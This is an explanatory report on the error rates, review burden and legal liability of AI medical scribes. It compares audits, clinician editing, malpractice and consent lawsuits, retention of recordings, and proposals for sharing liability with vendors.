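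Part of the 31.3% comes from the test's design. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes made up a name, sex or calendar date that a hospital's system would have supplied. Without these errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. The scribes' tendency to fill gaps instead of leaving them blank could still matter in a hospital when the record has no answer and the audio is unclear.

Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells software for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in showing that AI needs evaluation. But they used none of its products in the audit, and they published the evidence for all 618 findings. A physician on the team, who did not know which findings the AI reviewers had confirmed, agreed with 20 of 21 of them. An outside clinician agreed with 12 of 12.

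### Why the rates run from 5% to 70%

The audits measure different things, so their results are not competing estimates of one error rate. The table shows how much the definition matters.

| Audit | Drafts produced | Visits | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | July–August 2024 | Real | Drafts with a serious error | 5.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | July–August 2024 | Real | Drafts with any reported problem | 32% |
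| Anderson and colleagues | December 2024–February 2025 | Simulated | Key facts missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Fox and colleagues, strict review | June and August 2026 | Simulated | Drafts with a confirmed error | 31.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | By August 2024 | Scripts read aloud | Drafts with any error | 70% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient review | June and August 2026 | Simulated | Drafts with a confirmed error, in a sample of 115 | 96.5% |

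The two UC Davis rates come from the same physicians and the same 356 drafts. The rate is six times as high when it counts any problem instead of only serious ones. Someone could cite this study for either a 94.7% accuracy rate or a 32% error rate for AI scribes.

#### What the reviewers were told

Fox and colleagues measured how much the reviewer's instructions affect the number of errors confirmed. The same AI model reviewed 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the drafts twice, using the same drafts and transcripts each time. In the strict review, it had to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and it confirmed 9.3%. In the lenient review, it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, and it confirmed 79.0%.

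In the lenient review, 96.5% of the drafts had at least one confirmed error, compared with 27.8% in the strict one. Neither figure is the true rate, because many of the extra errors in the lenient review are minor or arguable, and the strict review probably rejected some that matter. The two clinicians also checked 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rated as important but then rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. They may have been inclined to agree, since between them they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

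The share of notes flagged also depends on the reviewer. A model from a different developer, given the same strict instructions, flagged 54.8% of the drafts, about twice as many as the first model. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

Strict instructions also change which kinds of error appear most common. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a detail is a matter of judgement and so easier to dispute. The strict reviewers confirmed 24.6% of possible fabrications but only 6.1% of possible omissions. This helps explain why omissions make up 23.1% of the errors in this audit and 54% to 84% of those in the audits by Biro, Anderson, Draper and their colleagues. The lower share doesn't mean that the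 2026 products leave out less, since omissions appeared in 15.4% of drafts in this audit, fairly close to the 18% at UC Davis.

#### Which visits, and what they divided by

The results of a simulation depend partly on which visits the researchers choose. In Fox and colleagues' study, the share of drafts with a confirmed error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% across four groups of consultations. Real visits add interruptions, relatives and background noise, but many are simpler than the cases researchers pick for a test.

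Some researchers count errors per sentence rather than per note, which gives much smaller numbers. Pimenta and colleagues (2025) did this in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a study at Tortus, the company whose scribe the NHS sites tested. Fox and colleagues report that doctors in the study found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences, and that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note had left out. At 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note would have about a one in four chance of containing a hallucination, assuming they occur independently.

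All the rates in the table are for drafts. Signed notes should contain fewer errors, because clinicians correct some before signing, but these audits don't show how many remain.

#### Older and newer versions

Most of the audits concern products that vendors have since updated. Biro and colleagues had finished their tests by August 2024, and the UC Davis pilot ended that month. Draper and colleagues collected their notes between August 2024 and January 2025, and Anderson and colleagues finished in February 2025. Ontario ran its test before its approved list took effect in April 2025. In the table, only the audit by Fox and colleagues covers products as they were in mid-2026.

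The drafts from 2026 still contained drug errors, omissions and inventions. It is unclear whether newer versions make fewer errors, because no team has run the same test on old and new versions of one product, and audits differ enough in method to hide a substantial improvement. None of the three vendors gave Fox and colleagues a version number, so anyone repeating the audit can identify the products only by date.

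### Notes written by people

Clinicians make mistakes too, so an error rate for AI drafts means little without the error rate for the notes they replace. Few researchers have measured both.

The largest comparison comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the audio, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which rates ten qualities, such as accuracy and organisation, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 50 points.

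The human notes scored higher than the AI-drafted notes in all five cases. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) gives the average scores for three of those cases.

| Case | Clinicians' notes | AI drafts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

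Noise probably explains most of the back pain result, but a scribe that fails in a noisy room is of little use in a busy emergency department. The other two gaps are smaller but still substantial. HealthDay reports that, across all the cases, the AI drafts fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of five, followed by organisation and usefulness.

The PDQI-9 is an imperfect scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores had almost no correlation (0.07). But such disagreement should blur the difference between two groups of notes, and it is unlikely to explain why raters who didn't know which notes were human scored the human notes higher in all five cases.

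The conditions favoured the clinicians, who were writing from recordings with no patients waiting. Federal Practitioner reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation and noted that professional scribes might have written even better notes. A doctor writing up the eighth visit of the afternoon from memory would probably score lower than the clinicians in the study.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. They work for or with Suki, a scribe vendor, and used recordings of 97 real visits by its customers. One physician in each of five specialties wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts, and Suki's software wrote its own. Specialists then compared the two sets of notes without knowing which was which.

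The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of five and the AI drafts 4.20. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI drafts and in 20% of the physicians' notes. Even so, they preferred the AI draft in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%.

The 20% figure is the most direct estimate of how often people invent things in notes, but it is hard to apply to an ordinary clinic. The physicians had not met the patients and could replay the recording, so they had less to add from their own observation and were less likely to misremember. A rate that high under these conditions may mean that the reviewers counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations. If so, they probably did the same with the AI drafts, and the 11-percentage-point difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate.

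Thoroughness and organisation were among the AI drafts' biggest weaknesses in the Veterans study but their main strengths in Suki's. Suki's researchers left out recordings too poor to transcribe, while the Veterans team deliberately included accents, noise and a mask. Suki's software also received some information about the patient and clinician. The Veterans average covers 11 products, some presumably much worse than others. A good AI scribe in a quiet room may well produce drafts close to the standard of a careful physician, but neither study shows that the typical product does so in a typical clinic.

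Suki has since criticised the PDQI-9. In Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*, the company says that reviewers of 84 pairs of notes disagreed about what counted as a hallucination, and argues that a scale for overall quality can miss an invented dose. The argument is sound, although Suki is developing a replacement for the scale.

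Anderson and colleagues cite research on an older technology, dictation, that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes. This range is as wide as the one for AI drafts, probably for similar reasons. Because clinicians had signed these notes, the findings also show that their own review misses errors.

### How much clinicians change, and what they miss

In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor also compared the draft with the final version for 960 of the notes. The median physician edit changed 9.0% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes went into the record unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed about a third of a typical draft, while family physicians changed about a twelfth.

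Physicians may have read the 14.9% of drafts they left unedited. They reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated, so careful physicians could have left many more than 14.9% unedited. But a draft signed without being read would also be recorded as unedited. Taylor and colleagues don't report whether the unedited drafts were the ones without errors, but they plan to examine how the editing data relate to physicians' ratings.

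A more useful audit would compare the draft, the signed note and the recording of the same visit, and count the errors that clinicians removed, missed or added. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no research had examined the edited note that goes into the chart. The Wisconsin trial's note scores don't fill that gap because they had no comparison.

Indirect evidence suggests that clinicians may miss errors in AI-drafted notes. Anderson and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and frequently missed clinically relevant errors. They also cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This bias may grow as the drafts improve, because clinicians who have read many correct notes have less reason to read the next one closely.

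Careful checking also takes time. The drafts in Anderson and colleagues' test averaged 444 words, which takes nearly two minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If clinicians who only skim spent 30 more seconds reading each draft, the extra time would more than cancel the saving of 22 seconds per encounter that Permanente estimated, and would use up about 40% of the 73 seconds that Stanford's emergency physicians saved.

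Clinicians could spend less time reviewing notes by concentrating on the parts where serious errors cluster. Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and medicines, any physical examination, the patient's name and sex where the record doesn't supply them, and the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud. They also recommend checking that planned tests or treatments aren't recorded as done. One draft listed an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as done that day when the patient still had to book it. These checks would catch many dangerous errors, but not omissions elsewhere in the note.

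Software can do only part of this work. Some AI scribes, including Abridge, already check their own drafts. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested how well AI models find errors when given both the transcript and the note. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing content. The most sensitive method they developed caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. In the other 63% of notes with an omission, the clinician who signs the note and is responsible for what it leaves out would still have to notice the gap from memory.

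## Legal responsibility for notes that were not properly checked

Checking an AI scribe's drafts more carefully catches more errors but saves clinicians less time. If an error in a signed note harms a patient, the clinician who signed it is usually legally responsible, even if an AI scribe drafted it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a malpractice case about an AI-drafted note. Patients have gone to court over recordings of their visits, some because they say nobody asked their permission and one because she wanted a copy.

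### What careful checking costs

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) estimated how long doctors take to review drafts by assuming a typical adult reading speed of 238 words a minute. The table applies that speed to texts of different lengths. The outpatient note length comes from *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, in which Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) measured nearly 3 million notes at a US academic medical centre. The transcript length is the average for 72 recorded consultations of about 20 minutes each in *The Influence of Online Health Information Seeking Before a Consultation*.

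| Text | Words | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI draft in a Melbourne emergency department | 168 | 42 seconds |
| Average AI draft in Anderson and colleagues' test | 444 | 1 minute 52 seconds |
| Median outpatient note in 2018 | 642 | 2 minutes 42 seconds |
| Average transcript | 2,657 | 11 minutes 10 seconds |

Reading both the outpatient note and the transcript takes nearly 14 minutes. Before the UCLA trial, physicians in the Nabla group took 4 minutes 30 seconds to write a note. Checking every line against the transcript would therefore take about three times as long as writing the note without help.

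The savings in the trials are far smaller. Nabla saved roughly 78 seconds per scribed note. The Wisconsin trial's saving of 22 minutes a day is about 116 seconds per scribed note for a practitioner who sees 16 patients a day and uses the scribe for 71% of them.

The logged time already includes any review clinicians did in the EHR, so only the time needed to read what they skipped should be subtracted from these savings. A clinician can read about 310 words in 78 seconds and about 460 in 116 seconds. A UCLA physician who had been skipping more than 310 words of each draft would therefore have lost the whole saving by reading everything.

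Nobody measured how much of their drafts the trial clinicians skipped. By the same rough estimate, a Nabla note took just under three minutes in total. A physician who read the whole draft would have had about 12 seconds left for corrections on a 642-word note, or about a minute on a 444-word one. Some physicians probably skimmed their longer drafts. But the log doesn't count long stretches of reading, so they may have read more than it shows.

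Ordinary notes are quicker to check than their length suggests. In Rule and colleagues' data, 59% of the text in the median note for 2018 was identical to the patient's previous note, and a doctor who checked that text last time can skim it. An AI draft of today's conversation is mostly new text, and it may also be longer. In *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care*, a preprint, notes written with an AI scribe averaged 13,629 characters, compared with 7,932 for notes written without any scribe. But Preiksaitis and colleagues found that scribed notes were slightly shorter in Stanford's emergency department.

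Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated that doctors could read every draft once and still save time. They compared 248 drafts from the Melbourne department with the notes that doctors finally submitted. Typing the submitted notes from scratch would have taken 17.4 hours at an average typing speed. Generating, reading and editing the drafts would have taken 10.3 hours, a saving of about 100 seconds per note. They modelled these times instead of measuring them, and one of their listed affiliations is the company that supplied the scribe. Their estimate also assumes that doctors typing from scratch would have written notes as long as the submitted ones.

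The same data show why review is worth the time. Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts, and 83% of them restored information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out. The study doesn't show how many other omissions the doctors missed.

Automation bias may make careful checking rarer over time. *Clinician as editor* (2024), an essay in *The Lancet*, predicts that notes which already seem complete "will be hard to resist". At the Abridge network, physicians accepted 80 to 90% of the AI's text unchanged. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians with six to twelve months' experience were about 12 percentage points more likely to keep a note than in their first month. They attribute this to physicians learning to work with the tool, but it would also happen if physicians had stopped reading closely.

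Abridge links its notes to the transcript, which makes a doubtful sentence quick to check, but a sentence missing from the note has no link. Clinicians can also write the riskiest part of the note themselves. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, writes her own assessment and plan because writing is part of how she thinks through a case.

### What a signature means in a negligence claim

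US malpractice law is mostly state law, but the basic test is similar across states. Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that a patient must show that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury led to damage the law recognises. Courts have held that the duty includes keeping competent medical records.

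Federal Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. Whether or not an AI scribe drafted the note, the signature identifies who is responsible for it, and a clinician who signs without reading it falsely implies that somebody checked it.

Yazdany described an error that shows how a legal claim could arise (slides in Lee, *AI in Clinical Practice*, April 2026 workshop, US National Academies). A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and her doctors decided to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

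Suppose a doctor signs that note unread, a colleague renews the prescription because of it, and the drug damages the patient's kidneys. The doctor owed the patient an accurate record but signed one that reversed the decision to stop the drug, and the patient can trace her injury to that error. The doctor's lawyers might argue that the colleague should have asked the patient about the drug, or that she knew she was supposed to stop taking it. A court could divide the blame between the two doctors, but the signature would make it hard for the doctor who signed the note to escape all of it.

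Unutzer considers the risk from any single note low, because the software must make a significant error, the physician must miss it, the note must fall below the standard of care and the patient must come to harm. The risk adds up over thousands of visits and is greater where patients see a different clinician each time, since each clinician relies on the previous one's notes.

It is less clear whether skimming a draft is negligent in itself. Courts compare clinicians with their reasonably careful peers, and in England a doctor has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the practice and the practice is logical. If most doctors skim, an expert witness could call skimming normal. But the patient's lawyer could point out that insurers and regulators tell doctors to review every note. A judge could also reasonably ask why a doctor would sign something without reading it.

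The patient's lawyer may be able to prove how long the doctor spent on the note. ProAssurance's *Always On*, guidance from a US malpractice insurer, warns that most malpractice suits include a request for the electronic record's metadata, which can show when a clinician opened and signed a note. In his part of the workshop slides, Lee, an emergency physician, describes a hypothetical doctor who signs a note in five seconds between patients. Five seconds is long enough to read about 20 words, so that time stamp would be difficult to explain to a jury.

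### Employers and vendors

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an injured patient will often sue the hospital along with the doctor. A hospital can also be at fault itself, for example if it bought an AI scribe without testing it or booked so many patients that nobody had time to check drafts. This gives hospitals a legal reason not to fill all the time saved with more appointments.

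A clinician who uses an AI scribe without the employer's approval is in a weaker legal position. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, an analysis of clinicians' online discussions, quotes one contributor's warning that a tool is not compliant unless the employer has reviewed it and signed the necessary privacy agreement. The discussions contained no independently verified case of patient harm.

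Vendors use contracts to limit their liability. According to KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), most vendors assign ownership of the output to the user and disclaim responsibility for it. A contract may also cap what the vendor will pay and require clinicians to review every draft. A large health system can negotiate these terms or ask the vendor to cover certain losses, but a doctor in a small practice usually has to accept the standard terms.

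The patient did not sign that contract and can still sue the vendor, though the claim would be difficult. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. The vendor would also argue that it sold a drafting tool, that the clinician's review was the safeguard, and that the injury happened because the clinician skipped that review.

### What insurers and regulators tell clinicians

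Malpractice insurers pay for these mistakes, so their advice is a fair guide to what they expect to defend in court. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas insurer TMLT, warns that clinicians may review notes less carefully as they get used to the software, and may assume that it captured everything important. It also raises the question of who is legally the author of an AI-drafted note. MICA's *AI Scribes Pose Liability Risks* tells practices to understand the risks before deciding to use a scribe. ProAssurance recommends finding out what the vendor keeps and for how long.

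Medical regulators take a similar position. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US licensing authorities, advised that physicians remain accountable for their use of AI. In Canada, *Advice to the Profession on the Responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Manitoba's medical regulator (CPSM), covers complete and accurate documentation and lists over-reliance as a concern. Ahpra, which regulates health practitioners in Australia, holds those who use an AI scribe responsible for checking that its records are accurate.

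Health and privacy authorities put more emphasis on the organisation that buys the software. According to a summary by the Canadian law firm BLG (2026), health organisations in Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta should get patients' consent, require human review, forbid vendors to train on the data, and keep little data outside the medical record. Guidance from British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC BC) also covers consent, accuracy and retention. NHS England's April 2025 guidance warned NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims arising from the use of a scribe, and advised them to set out each side's responsibilities in the supplier's contract.

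This guidance leaves clinicians with the duty to review notes but without the time to do it. A hospital can satisfy much of the guidance with a written policy requiring clinicians to review all notes, even if its schedule leaves only seconds for each review.

#### Whether a scribe is a medical device

If a regulator classed scribes as medical devices, vendors would have to meet safety requirements before selling them, and less would depend on the clinician's check. Most US scribes fall outside Food and Drug Administration oversight because, as Topaz and colleagues explain, they often count as administrative tools. That classification is hard to justify, since a note that lists the wrong drug can affect treatment as directly as a faulty prescribing program.

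NHS England said in 2025 guidance that scribes which use generative AI to summarise conversations would probably qualify as medical devices. But in August 2026, Stanciuc reported that 27 scribes were in use and that none was regulated as a medical device. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration does not consider a scribe a medical device if it only transcribes and summarises, but may if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment the clinician never mentioned.

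### Bills based on invented content

A clinic that bills from an unchecked note may charge for care that never happened. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a programme such as Medicare. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether the claim is true.

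Overlooking one invented sentence in a note is a mistake, not fraud. A doctor who habitually signs notes unread and lets the clinic bill from them faces more legal risk, because a court could see the habit as reckless. Billing a visit one level higher brings in about $50, while the penalty for a single false claim could be several hundred times that.

The visit level depends mainly on the difficulty of the decisions or the time spent, so an invented diagnosis could raise the bill. An invented physical examination is dangerous for the patient but may not change the bill. Clinicians worried about billing should first check the assessment and plan, which are also the parts that matter most to the next doctor.

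A clinic that later discovers such errors must return any Medicare overpayment it has identified, in addition to fixing the notes. Knowingly keeping the money can itself lead to a claim under the Act.

### Malpractice cases: none decided so far

In *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, Brady (2026) found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told him "that doesn't mean there are zero". No such case appears to have become public since.

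The lack of cases is weak evidence that the notes are safe. Most American clinicians who use scribes started in 2025 or 2026, patients often have about two years to sue, and a case can take several more years to reach a verdict. Hospitals also settle many claims confidentially, and a patient may never learn that a scribe drafted the note that misled the next doctor.

Some errors get past review. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient who had agreed to AI transcription later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter. Nothing suggests that the error harmed her physically, so she might struggle to win a negligence claim, but it could affect how other doctors treat her. UCLA Health reports one mild patient safety event in the UCLA trial, which covered about 72,000 visits with and without a scribe. The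 trial lasted two months and was not designed to detect rare harm.

Transcription errors by older dictation software can lead to serious injury. Topaz and colleagues describe a report that read "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow" and led to an unnecessary procedure. Another error, about a tumour's location, led to surgery on the wrong site. Courts have accepted that poor records can cause this kind of injury, according to Unutzer, so a patient harmed by an AI-drafted note would not need a new legal theory.

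### Suits over recording without consent

Patients can sue over a recording without showing physical harm, so these cases are easier to bring than malpractice suits, and they were filed first.

In November 2025 a patient named Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego. According to Medscape's *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, he alleges that a clinic recorded his routine physical in July 2025 without telling him or asking his permission. He also alleges that his chart stated he had consented. If he is right, nobody corrected a false statement about the AI scribe before it entered his record.

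In a second suit, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, the plaintiffs accuse Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services of using Abridge without proper consent. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) lists the laws they rely on, including California's Invasion of Privacy Act, the state's medical confidentiality law and the federal Wiretap Act. Paubox's *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits* explains that plaintiffs use older laws about recording because California's newer AI laws deal mostly with disclosure and deception. No final judgment in either case appears to be public.

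Paul Hastings' *AI transcription tools* describes a ruling under California's wiretapping law in a dispute outside medicine, where a vendor's software monitored customer calls. The court let the claim proceed because the vendor was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes, whether or not it did. If other judges apply this reasoning to clinics, a vendor's promise not to train on patients' conversations may offer less protection than a system that makes such training impossible.

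Complying with HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, is not a complete defence because other statutes can require separate consent, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The firm compares the new suits to earlier ones over tracking software on hospital websites, where plaintiffs used fixed statutory damages to press for settlements. California's law allows $5,000 per violation, so one unlawful recording could cost as much as two and a half years of the extra revenue the five-site study estimated for a clinician with a scribe.

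About eleven US states require everyone in a recorded conversation to consent, including a spouse or carer in the room. ArcaMax reports that patients at UC San Diego Health give written consent once a year and that everyone present agrees aloud at each visit. ProAssurance recommends asking at every visit and documenting the answer. *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC (unrelated to the software company Epic), quotes a lawyer who says consent should be separate from the usual forms and patients should be able to withdraw it.

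Asking properly also takes time. If the question and answer take ten seconds, they use nearly half of the 23 seconds per note that Nabla saved across all visits in the UCLA trial. Those ten seconds are worth spending to avoid a lawsuit, but EHR logs would not record them.

### Why deleted recordings matter

Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2025 that the Abridge network keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, but most US institutions delete transcripts once the clinician has finalised the note. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient support group's summary of their article, gives fear of malpractice suits as the main reason for deletion. Institutions keep a transcript long enough for the clinician to edit the note but delete it before a lawyer would usually file a claim.

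Without the recording, a court has the signed note and two people's memories of a conversation that may have happened years earlier. The note will often carry the most weight because it dates from the visit. If the scribe invented the disputed line, the patient has to persuade a jury to believe her memory over the note.

Deleting recordings can also hurt doctors. Omissions are the most common error in most audits, so a recording will sometimes include a doctor's warning or question about an allergy that the draft left out. A doctor who has only the note could lose a case they would have won with the recording. Hospital lawyers are right that recordings also preserve careless remarks and missed symptoms, and nobody has compared how often recordings would contain evidence that helps the doctor and how often they would contain evidence that hurts.

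Patients may not be able to get the recording even while it exists. In 2026 a Washington state judge ruled that a patient of The Vancouver Clinic had no right to the audio of her visit. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the judge considered the recording administrative, like a doctor's handwritten notes. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests more disputes may follow. Patients can record visits on their own phones, with consent where the law requires it. A hospital that has deleted its own recording could then have nothing to check the patient's against.

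Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* points out that hospitals must also decide whether to keep prompts, confidence scores and rejected suggestions. Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant evidence. Routine deletion before then is usually lawful, and Canadian privacy guidance encourages it because the theft of a stored recording of a medical visit would be serious.

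Goodman and Morgan propose ways to keep transcripts without exposing hospitals to more lawsuits. A hospital could remove everything that identifies the patient and clinician. Researchers could still measure errors, but the transcripts would not help a particular patient in court. It could also keep transcripts strictly for quality improvement, in which case the law may protect them from lawyers' requests. Legislators could create a "blackout" period during which nobody could use a transcript in a malpractice suit.

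A strong objection to a blackout is that it would deny injured patients the best evidence of what happened. But hospitals that delete their recordings already deny it to them. Patients would be no worse off than under current practice, though much worse off than under a law requiring hospitals to keep recordings and hand them over. Because a blackout would let researchers compare recordings with signed notes, it makes most sense as a temporary measure while they find out how often the notes are wrong.

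### Sharing liability with vendors

Magan objects in *Liable Either Way* that clinicians carry the whole risk, because they are liable for the software's mistakes if they use it and could be liable for a worse outcome if they don't. The first point applies well to AI scribes, but the second applies poorly because clinicians can write good notes without a scribe, and a patient would struggle to prove that the lack of one caused an injury.

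Topaz and colleagues want clearer rules on who is responsible when a scribe makes an error, and cite a call from Australasian surgeons to update civil liability law for harm involving AI. There is a good case for giving vendors a share of the liability. The vendor chooses the model, controls the updates and can see errors across thousands of clinics, while a doctor sees only their own. Vendors also sell these products on time savings, which are larger when clinicians check less. A vendor that paid some of the compensation for resulting injuries would have more reason to report its error rates and make omissions easier to spot.

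Vendors can reply that only the clinician was in the room, and that doctors who know somebody else will pay may read even less carefully. Vendors would probably also raise prices to cover the risk, which would hurt small practices most. These are reasons to split liability rather than move all of it to the vendor, so a clinician who signed a note after five seconds should still bear part of the loss.

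Deciding who is responsible for an error is harder. A wrong dose in the signed note could come from the patient, the speech recognition, the language model or the doctor's own edit. Identifying the source requires the recording, the draft and the signed note, and a hospital that deletes the recording after 30 days will rarely have all three. A contract that shares liability would have to require the hospital to keep these records for longer, or the vendor could dispute almost every claim.

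The European Union's approach does not depend on such contracts. A 2024 directive treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim against its maker without proving negligence. It is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive does not cover the US, the UK, Canada or Australia, and patients in the EU will still have to show that the draft was defective and that the defect, not only the clinician's failure to read it, caused the harm.
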